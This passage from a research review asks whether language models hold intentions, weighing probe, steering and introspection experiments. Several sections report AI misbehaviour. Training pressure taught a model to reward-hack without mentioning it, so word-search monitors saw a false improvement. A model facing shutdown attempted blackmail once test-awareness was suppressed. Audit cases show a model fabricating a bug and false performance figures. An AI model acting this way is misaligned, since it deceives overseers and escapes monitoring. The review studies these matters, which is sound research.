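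The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The probes scored at least 0.98 on anachronisms and social behaviour in every model, 0.81 to 0.96 on sports, and only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction.

Logical deduction was also the task where a chain of thought helped most, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%. A chain made almost no difference to the model's judgements of social behaviour. So the probes could decode the answer in advance mainly when the model could have answered without a chain.

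Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, that had to decide whether to call a tool such as a weather service. Probes on the models' internal states just before the first token of the chain of thought predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.9 on both sets of test problems. These early predictions matched those of probes at the end of the chain more than 80% of the time, and the later probes almost always predicted the model's decision correctly.

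The study has no comparison with a predictor that reads only the prompt, and the prompt may reveal a lot about whether the model will call a tool. Some problems list no tools, and others list only tools that don't fit the request. Someone who saw only such a prompt could often predict that the model won't call one.

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) included that comparison. The model, Qwen3-8B, read part of a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. Before the chain of thought, a probe on the model's states predicted the decision with a score of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of a predictor that used only the text. After the chain of thought, the probe scored 0.976. Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned a copy of the model to decide without reasoning, and in that copy a probe at the prompt position scored 0.997.

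| Model and task | Before the chain | Text-only predictor | After the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, social behaviour | 0.996 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B, logical deduction | 0.878 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, calling a tool | Above 0.9 | Not tested | Close to 1 |
| Qwen3-8B, speaking or staying silent | 0.664 | 0.631 | 0.976 |
| Qwen3-8B tuned to decide directly, same task | 0.997 | 0.621 | No chain |

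These results are consistent if a decision is readable early when the model doesn't need a chain of thought to make it. Qwen3-8B clearly needed one. Without it, the model spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. The copy that decides directly had learned to do without a chain of thought, but its high score is weak evidence of planning because the decision was the next token it would write.

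Mendi and Bent also report one of the few comparisons of a reasoning model before and after further reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-8B on the conversation task with GRPO, using two rewards. One depended only on whether the decision was correct, and the other added a 30% bonus for a correct decision that changed when they cut the chain short. Neither reward made much difference to when the decision became readable.

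This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because the training hardly improved the model's decisions either. GRPO scores each answer only relative to the others sampled for the same prompt, so the model learns nothing when all eight answers give the same wrong decision, which tends to happen when the model is confidently wrong.

### Steering the decision and watching the chain

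Esakkiraja and colleagues built a steering vector for calling a tool from the model's internal states just before the chain of thought. At the strongest settings, adding or subtracting the vector reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

The chains of thought changed along with the decisions. A user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music. With steering, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified the changes in the chains. On one of the tests, they gave the same classification to 58 of the cases where steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of those, the model had invented facts, default values or wishes that the user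 never expressed.

Cox and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they steered their models towards wrong answers. One model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, a model wrote only true statements and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Random vectors of the same size also changed some answers, but always fewer than the probe's direction did.

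The reasoning leads up to the new decision, which looks like preparation, but the experiments don't show that the state before the chain controlled what came later, because both teams added their vectors at every token of the chain. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer with a chain than without one. On one test, the strongest steering suppressed 49% of tool calls with a chain and 18% without one. If the early state had already fixed the decision, the chain should not have made it so much easier to change. A cleaner experiment would add the vector only at the last token of the prompt.

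The steered states might also be beliefs about the question. A direction that separates "yes" from "no" on sports questions could encode whether the model considers the statement plausible. Strengthening a false belief would change both the reasoning and the answer, just as a person who was wrong about Messi would argue sincerely from that mistake. Similarly, the vector for tool calls could encode the belief that an available tool suits the request.

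Another experiment by Cox and colleagues is evidence against the models being committed to a particular answer. When they replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they inserted a chain with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, even though the probes had predicted those answers almost perfectly in advance.

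A forecast or a belief would respond to new evidence in this way, but so would an aim to answer correctly, because someone with that aim should drop an answer that their reasoning seems to refute. The result therefore counts against an intention to give a particular answer, but not against a more general aim that the answer serves.

Cox and colleagues also steered a reasoning model and report that its answers rarely changed, whether they used the probe's direction or random ones. They consider this consistent with their other results, but it leaves little evidence that an early state controlled the answer in that model.

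### Estimates of success

Reward makes it useful for a model to represent whether it is about to succeed, and probes can recover this information from reasoning models. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) divides reasoning chains into chunks that each end in an intermediate answer. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on mathematics problems, probes could predict from the model's internal states partway through a chunk whether the next intermediate answer would be correct, and their predictions were best just before the answer.

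R1-Distill-Llama-8B learned to reason by imitating reasoning chains from the larger model DeepSeek-R1, without reinforcement learning (RL) for reasoning. Dong and colleagues could also predict correctness from the states of base models. A model can therefore encode an estimate of its success without reasoning RL, although RL may make the estimate more accurate. None of these studies measured the estimate in the same model before and after such training.

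A probe for correctness, like a probe for decisions, needs a text-only comparison, because some problems are visibly harder than others. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison for a model that passes its states through the same layers several times. The probe read the first 48 tokens of responses that had not yet stated an answer by that point. It predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text and 0.641 for a classifier based on which words appeared.

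Even this advantage depends partly on how the visible text is read, because another method of reading it did about as well as the states across different questions. Some signal remained when comparing two answers to the same question, where the question's difficulty could not explain it.

Predicting the final verdict is also a rough way to detect an estimate of success, since a chain can be going well and still end in a wrong answer. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trains some of its probes on a more exact target. The researchers stop a chain at some step, have the model finish it many times, and record the fraction of correct answers. This is the same quantity as p(s) in the formula for V, except that the reasoning model, rather than the base model, writes the continuations.

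To show selection, researchers would need evidence that the model acts on its estimate, and some evidence suggests that models often don't. Esakkiraja and colleagues note that the signal found in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* is available early enough for a program to stop the model once it has a correct answer. A model that made full use of the signal would already have stopped. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers copied states from a chain into another run and recovered the correct answer, even though the chain had ended in a wrong one. A reasoning model can carry the information it needs to succeed and not act on it, as the chess network did when it rejected a winning sacrifice.

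Steering could directly test whether the estimate helps to select what the model does next. It would if raising the estimate made the model stop and answer, and lowering it made the model go back and check. Even then, the estimate would not be an intention to give a particular answer, because the same estimate could accompany any answer.

### When a choice settles

The best evidence of selection comes from resampling. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) takes a finished chain of thought and has the model continue it many times from each step to estimate the distribution of outcomes at that step. If 55 of 100 continuations from the third step end in a refusal, and 98 of 100 from the fourth, then the outcome was still open after the third step, and the fourth made refusal almost certain.

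Using this method, the paper finds that reasoning models are often uncertain at first and settle on a course of action during the chain of thought. States at intermediate steps carry a lot of information about the probability of each outcome. The features that encode future behaviour differ from those researchers usually use for steering, and the paper bases a new steering method on this finding.

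Settling of this kind meets only part of the test, because the text already written may be enough to determine the answer. If a chain contains "so I should refuse", almost any predictor would predict a refusal, including a base model that treats the chain as someone else's writing. A probe at the end of the chain has the same weakness. Mendi and Bent warn that it may recover what the model has just written, and this could explain part of the jump from 0.664 to 0.976.

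The written reasoning does have some influence of its own. When Mendi and Bent cut chains in half, many decisions changed, but even more changed when they replaced the missing text with filler of the same length. Much of the apparent effect of the reasoning therefore came from disturbing its format. Compared with the filler, keeping the first half of the real chain still had a modest but statistically reliable effect, moving decisions back towards those the model made with its full reasoning.

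A written plan can guide a model much as a note guides a forgetful person. The note may have come from an intention, but it doesn't show whether the person still has that intention or is only following the note. To find out which is true of a model, an experimenter would have to alter the model's internal states while leaving the text unchanged, then check whether the model still follows the written plan.

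### Reasoning that models do not write down

Models can also do some of their reasoning without writing a chain of thought, and this ability seems to depend heavily on pretraining. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models reason when they cannot write a chain and how well they can control what their chains contain. Lower perplexity in the base model (better prediction of text) and some changes to the architecture improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models could increase control over the chain.

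draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that better-predicting base models become assistants that can do more without a chain. The post adds that looped architectures, like the one in the study of early correctness, can increase the ability further.

Cox and colleagues found that a model's answer could be read before its chain of thought mostly on problems where the model didn't need the chain. As base models improve, they should need the chain for fewer problems, and probes should find more answers in advance. Better prediction alone could produce this change, so it wouldn't by itself show that reward had created intentions. Reward could still determine what a model uses its unwritten reasoning for, which a measure of ability doesn't show.

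The evidence about control over the chain is less consistent. Earlier work by OpenAI found that control increased with model size but fell quickly with more post-training and longer reasoning, whereas the later study finds that reinforcement learning can increase it. The effect probably depends on the kind of training as well as the amount. OpenAI also describes both quantities as imperfect proxies for how well a person or program could detect a model's behaviour from its chain. A model that can leave something out of its chain doesn't necessarily do so.

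### Training against the written reasoning

Training can make a model's chain of thought less informative even if nobody asks the model to hide anything. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning and did not contribute to any production model. Google looked for reward hacks, which are ways to earn reward without properly doing the task.

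*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures showing that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while characteristics of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the written reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so pressure on the written reasoning probably caused the decline in the first run.

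If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Openly discussed hacks would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. Someone monitoring the run by searching for suspicious words would have seen an improvement while the behaviour got worse.

The odds of a silent hack against an open one rose from 0.13 to 0.57, but training could have produced the whole shift by favouring a kind of chain of thought that the model already wrote 11% of the time, without teaching it to conceal a plan. Under a KL penalty with weight β, subtracting c from the reward whenever a text mentions a hack multiplies that text's probability by exp(−c/β). The odds rose by a factor of about 4.5, or e^1.5, so a deduction of 1.5β would have been enough.

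When a model hacks a task without mentioning it in its chain of thought, it may have represented the plan without writing it down, or the hack may have developed one token at a time, with no early state that encoded it. Google's figures can't distinguish these cases because they compare chains with solutions and include no probes. They do show that the absence of a shortcut from the chain is poor evidence that the model won't take it, at least after training that put pressure on the chain.

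The etiological view, on which a thing's function is the effect it was selected for, gives one way to describe the change. Training reinforces written reasoning that helps produce good answers when reward depends only on the answer. If a grader also penalises some of the content of that reasoning, training reinforces text that avoids the penalty, whether or not the text matches what the model goes on to do.

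Training pressure on chains of thought does not always damage them. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the chains of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during some of their reinforcement learning. Its analyses showed no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still expects that enough such pressure would make chains less informative, and it continues to avoid grading them.

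## Models' reports of what they meant to say, and internal evidence from agents

A person who misspeaks often notices at once, because the word that came out differs from the one they had in mind. If a language model could make the same comparison, its answer to "Did you mean to say that?" would depend on a state it held before the word appeared. Experimenters can test this by changing that earlier state and asking again.

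### Asking a model whether it meant a word

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude models a short sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked for the word that came to mind. Lindsey filled in the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread", then asked whether the model had meant to say it or whether it was an accident. Models typically answered that it was an accident.

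Lindsey then added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations while it processed the sentence, before the forced reply. The vector was the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread", minus its average activations for 100 other words. With the vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the forced word less often and sometimes made up a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind.

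A vector for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, so the model wasn't just reacting to a disturbance. Adding the "bread" vector only while the model read the follow-up question did not work either, so the concept had to be present before the forced word. Lindsey also measured whether the model could still copy the sentence, to check that the vector had not overwritten the text.

The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine released models in the study. Many of the others showed it to some degree, but a small reduction could appear by chance even in a model that never uses its earlier states. Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words at each of five strengths and at many layers, then compared models by their largest reduction at any setting. If a model had a 90% chance of disowning a forced word at every setting, chance would move each measured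 rate by about 4 percentage points, and the lowest of 50 such rates would be around 80%.

### Why a forecast would pass the same check

The experiment shows that the model's answer depends on comparing the word with something the model computed earlier. Lindsey calls that earlier state the model's prior "intentions" because "the Assistant's predictions are what gets sampled". Using the term this way makes any prediction of the model's own next word an intention, which presupposes what the argument about reinforcement learning has to establish.

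A forecaster with no intentions would give the same answers. Suppose someone reading the conversation wants to know whether the reply was an accident. Let a be the share of replies that are accidents, q the probability that an accident produces this particular word, and p the probability that the speaker would have chosen it. Bayes' rule gives

P(accident | word) = a·q / (a·q + (1 − a)·p).

If a is 1%, q is 1 in 10,000 and p is 1 in 10 million, the probability of an accident is 91%. If an experimenter manipulates the reader's expectations so that p becomes 1 in 100, that probability falls to about 0.01%. The reader's judgment changes in the same way as Claude's, even though the reader never intended to say anything.

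The layers involved also suggest that the model's report of what it meant to say may depend on a different state from the one that selects the word. In a related experiment with the same opening prompt, Lindsey added the vector and let the model answer freely. The model tended to name the inserted concept, and in Opus 4.1 this worked best when the vector was added about two thirds of the way through the layers. But adding the vector at that depth did not make the model accept a forced word as its own. Acceptance peaked when the vector was added slightly past the halfway point.

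The vector could also work more simply, by altering how the model represents the sentence. Lindsey added it at the words of the sentence, and everything the model computes later draws on its states there. Even if the model stored no planned answer and worked out afresh what it would have said, it would be using an altered version of the sentence. Adding the vector only at the last position before the reply, where the model selects its word, would better test whether it uses a stored choice.

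Disowning a forced word also demonstrates only part of outcome-sensitivity. To test for the rest, as with the couplets, an experimenter would still have to record the word the model would have given, force a different one, and see whether the model returns to the original.

### Replications with inserted concepts

Several teams have repeated another experiment from the same study, in which researchers tell the model that they may insert a "thought" into its activations and ask whether it detects one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the inserted concept in about 20% of trials. The released models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion.

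Base models did not do this well. They often reported a thought when there was none, and no base model scored above zero after Lindsey subtracted false alarms. Lindsey concludes that post-training is key to eliciting the ability. Post-training might do this only by teaching models to report states that base models also have.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the detection result in an open 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and in two larger models. The researchers steered the model only during the first turn, so its later answer had to draw on stored states, as in the test with the forced word. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also found some detection in open models that its controls could not explain, but the results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Models often detected that something was unusual but could not identify it, and they tended to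 guess common words. Similarly, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) finds that models use separate circuits in different layers to detect an insertion and to name its content.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect insertions, but argues that they may only be sensitive to irregularities, which they then report, rather than representing their own state as unusual. The same doubt applies to the forced word. "It was an accident" could reflect the model's knowledge of its own plan, or only that "bread" is surprising after a sentence about a painting.

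### States that dispose a model to write a word

Researchers can also look for states about upcoming output without asking the model anything. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method called the Jacobian lens and applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens estimates how a small change to a state would affect what the model writes from that point on. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

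J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ],

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The average covers that position and all later positions t′ in 1,000 passages of text. Multiplying a state by J_ℓ and applying the model's output layer gives a ranked list of words that the state disposes the model to write, now or later. Unlike an ordinary probe, the lens looks for directions that affect the model's output on average.

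The title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once. The directions the lens identifies seem to play a similar role, although they account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. For example, when the researchers replaced "France" with "China" along these directions, the model's answers about capital, language and continent all changed.

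Some of these states pass the control and preparation tests. Before Sonnet 4.5 wrote the second line of a couplet, the lens showed "fight" as the rhyme. Replacing it with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the model also chose a different word before the rhyme, as Claude 3.5 Haiku had done. In another example, the model had chosen option A and had to repeat that choice or switch, depending on whether the outcome had made it "happy" or "sad". The lens showed words for the appropriate strategy, and swapping the two strategies reversed the choice in both cases.

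Although the prompt named both strategies, only the appropriate one was strongly present in the lens. The instructions largely determined the answer, so this is weak evidence that the model had settled on it. The model seemed less settled when the choice was open, as when the researchers asked it to think of a sport, among other things, and then name it. Just before it wrote "Soccer", the lens ranked the alternatives in much the same order as the model's output probabilities did. The model was therefore still representing the alternatives according to their probability, as a forecaster would. Replacing "Soccer" with "Rugby" changed the answer, but the researchers did this at every position, so the result doesn't show that the model had stored a choice earlier.

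The lens can also detect a state that describes upcoming text but does not control it. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish". Replacing that state with one for "French" changed the model's answers to questions about the language, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. But when the model continued the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Whether a state controls the output it describes can depend on the task, and some routine choices about upcoming text do not depend on these states.

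### How training changes these states

The workspace exists in base models, so it does not require reward or post-training. Post-training does change when information about the model's reply appears there. In one test, a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol and said that the pain was gone. While the post-trained model was reading this sentence, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous". At the same point, the base model's states concerned the pain. The two models later gave similar replies, but the base model tended to represent the content of its reply only when its turn began. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern in nine messages that mentioned a bereavement.

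They suggest that the post-trained model no longer has to predict the user's next word, so it can use these positions to prepare its answer. This fits the usual practice of computing the training loss only on text the model wrote. If so, post-training can make states about the model's own output appear earlier. But an early "dangerous" may be an assessment of the dose rather than a plan to warn the user.

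A comparison across four checkpoints helps separate the effects of imitation and reward. Researchers deliberately trained a model to cheat on coding tasks. They first fine-tuned it on invented documents that described ways of cheating, then applied reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and finally safety training with RLHF. Gurnee and colleagues gave each checkpoint 40 ordinary coding requests and forced the reply to begin with "I". In a baseline without the documents or reinforcement learning, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were almost absent from the lens. They were common after fine-tuning on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then made them more common, and safety training made them less common.

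Training on text had therefore introduced these states, and reward had strengthened them. Half of the requests involved no test the model could cheat on, so the words may reflect what the model had learned about itself from the documents more than a plan for the particular answer.

Imitation can also produce states that guide behaviour. The researchers took unfinished tasks, added a question asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on what it was doing, and trained it to imitate answers based on ethical principles. The loss covered only these reflections, and the tests never asked the model to reflect. On a test of whether the model would admit that an earlier agent's work was fabricated, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the score to 0.22, but had no effect on the model without this training.

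This training did not reward Haiku 4.5 for honest reports, yet the model acquired states that made its reports more honest. It had already been through post-training, however, so earlier rewards could have caused such states to influence its behavior.

### Options that a model represents but does not take

A model can represent a possible action internally without taking it. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant with access to a company's email. It learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. As the model read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and the beginning of "blackmail", but the model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs.

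Gurnee and colleagues then removed directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", which indicated that the model recognised the situation as a test. The model then wrote that this was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. So recognising the test had been one of the things keeping it from attempting blackmail, though it still declined in most of the altered runs, often on ethical grounds. A monitor that treated "leverage" and "blackmail" as an intention would have been wrong in every original run.

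The researchers also examined cases from the safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, including some in which the model did act. In one, the model failed to find a bug in a program, decided to insert one, and presented it as one it had found. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before the model's text mentioned anything deceptive. In another case, the lens showed "manipulation" when the model typed false performance figures into a file.

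These states might have helped cause the deception, or they might only have described it. The researchers don't report changing them to find out. The lens also lists concepts without showing how they relate, so "fake" could reflect either a plan to fake something or a belief that something is fake. In a case from Claude Opus 4.5's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), the same word appeared when the model read search results that a tester had fabricated, and there it was an accurate judgement about someone else's text.

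Another experiment comes closer to testing outcome-sensitivity, because it forced the model away from a choice it would have made. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. When it had a clear preference, they began its answer with the other option. Immediately after that, "BUT" became prominent in the lens. It was much weaker in the base model, and also when the answer began with the option the post-trained model preferred.

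The model nevertheless argued for the forced option in 88% of cases. In 11% it ended its turn, and in the one remaining case it backtracked but wrote that it had no preferences. When the forced text contained a factual error or gave someone else an implausible preference, the model argued for it only 3% of the time. In those cases, it could work out the right answer again from the prompt or general knowledge. It could not work out its own preference that way, so returning to the preferred option would have been much better evidence of a stored commitment.

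Post-training had added a state that responded to the conflict, but the state did not make the model return to its choice. A forecaster would behave similarly, since an answer that begins with option B is strong evidence that its author favours B. A person might also defend a choice they had announced by mistake, especially if little depended on it. The result counts against a firm intention to choose the preferred option, but it doesn't show that the model had no preference.

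### A reasoning model in a grid world

When an agent moves towards a goal, experimenters can compare its moves with both the best route and whatever they decode from its internal states. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal square in grids between 7 and 15 squares wide. Before each move, it received its instructions and a text version of the whole grid, then reasoned and chose a direction. It made an optimal move 97% of the time in the smallest grids and 79% in the largest.

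The researchers trained a small neural probe to recover the grid from the model's states just before the model began to reason. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average, but recovered walls less well. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded grid, compared with about 87% on the real one.

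Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many failures came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That may be right, but there are only four possible moves and often two of them are optimal, so many mistakes would be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. Repeating the calculation with maps decoded from other grids would show how many.

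A second probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once, so that it could not build a route from its own earlier guesses. It predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time from the model's states before reasoning and 66.5% of the time from those after. From the states before reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

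Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because routes often continue in a straight line. If each move repeated the last one 70% of the time, a predictor that guessed the first move at random and then repeated it would get all five moves right 6% of the time (0.25 × 0.7⁴). The higher score after the reasoning is also weak evidence of a hidden plan, because by then the model had usually written down its move. The decoded plan matches the agent's next move fairly well but provides little evidence that the agent had planned a detailed route.

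The probed states also failed the control test. The researchers took states from a version of the grid with the agent or goal in a different place, where the model made a different move, and copied them into the original run. Copying one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 runs. Copying every layer at once did change it, whether at the grid squares or just before the answer. But the first is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, and the second largely transfers the answer itself. The information that guides the move may therefore be spread across layers, and the experiments don't identify a stored route that controls the move.

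The agent's behaviour provides the most direct evidence about outcome-sensitivity. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the agent collected the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it collected the key in 17% of runs. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. By that test, the agent had mostly collected the key in order to get through the door.

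The remaining 17% suggests that the agent was somewhat drawn to keys even when it didn't need them. In the runs without a door, three quarters of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions did not always override this association. If so, both the goal in the prompt and a habit learned from training text influenced the agent's moves.

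Dropping the key when there is no door doesn't require a stored intention either, because each new prompt restates the goal and shows the current grid. The agent could calculate every move from scratch, as the chess network does. In a stronger test, the model would choose between two equally distant goal squares without writing down its choice, and the whole task would run in one continuous transcript. After a few moves, the experimenter could put the agent slightly closer to the other goal. An agent that recalculated each time would then tend to switch, while one that had settled on a goal would keep heading for it.
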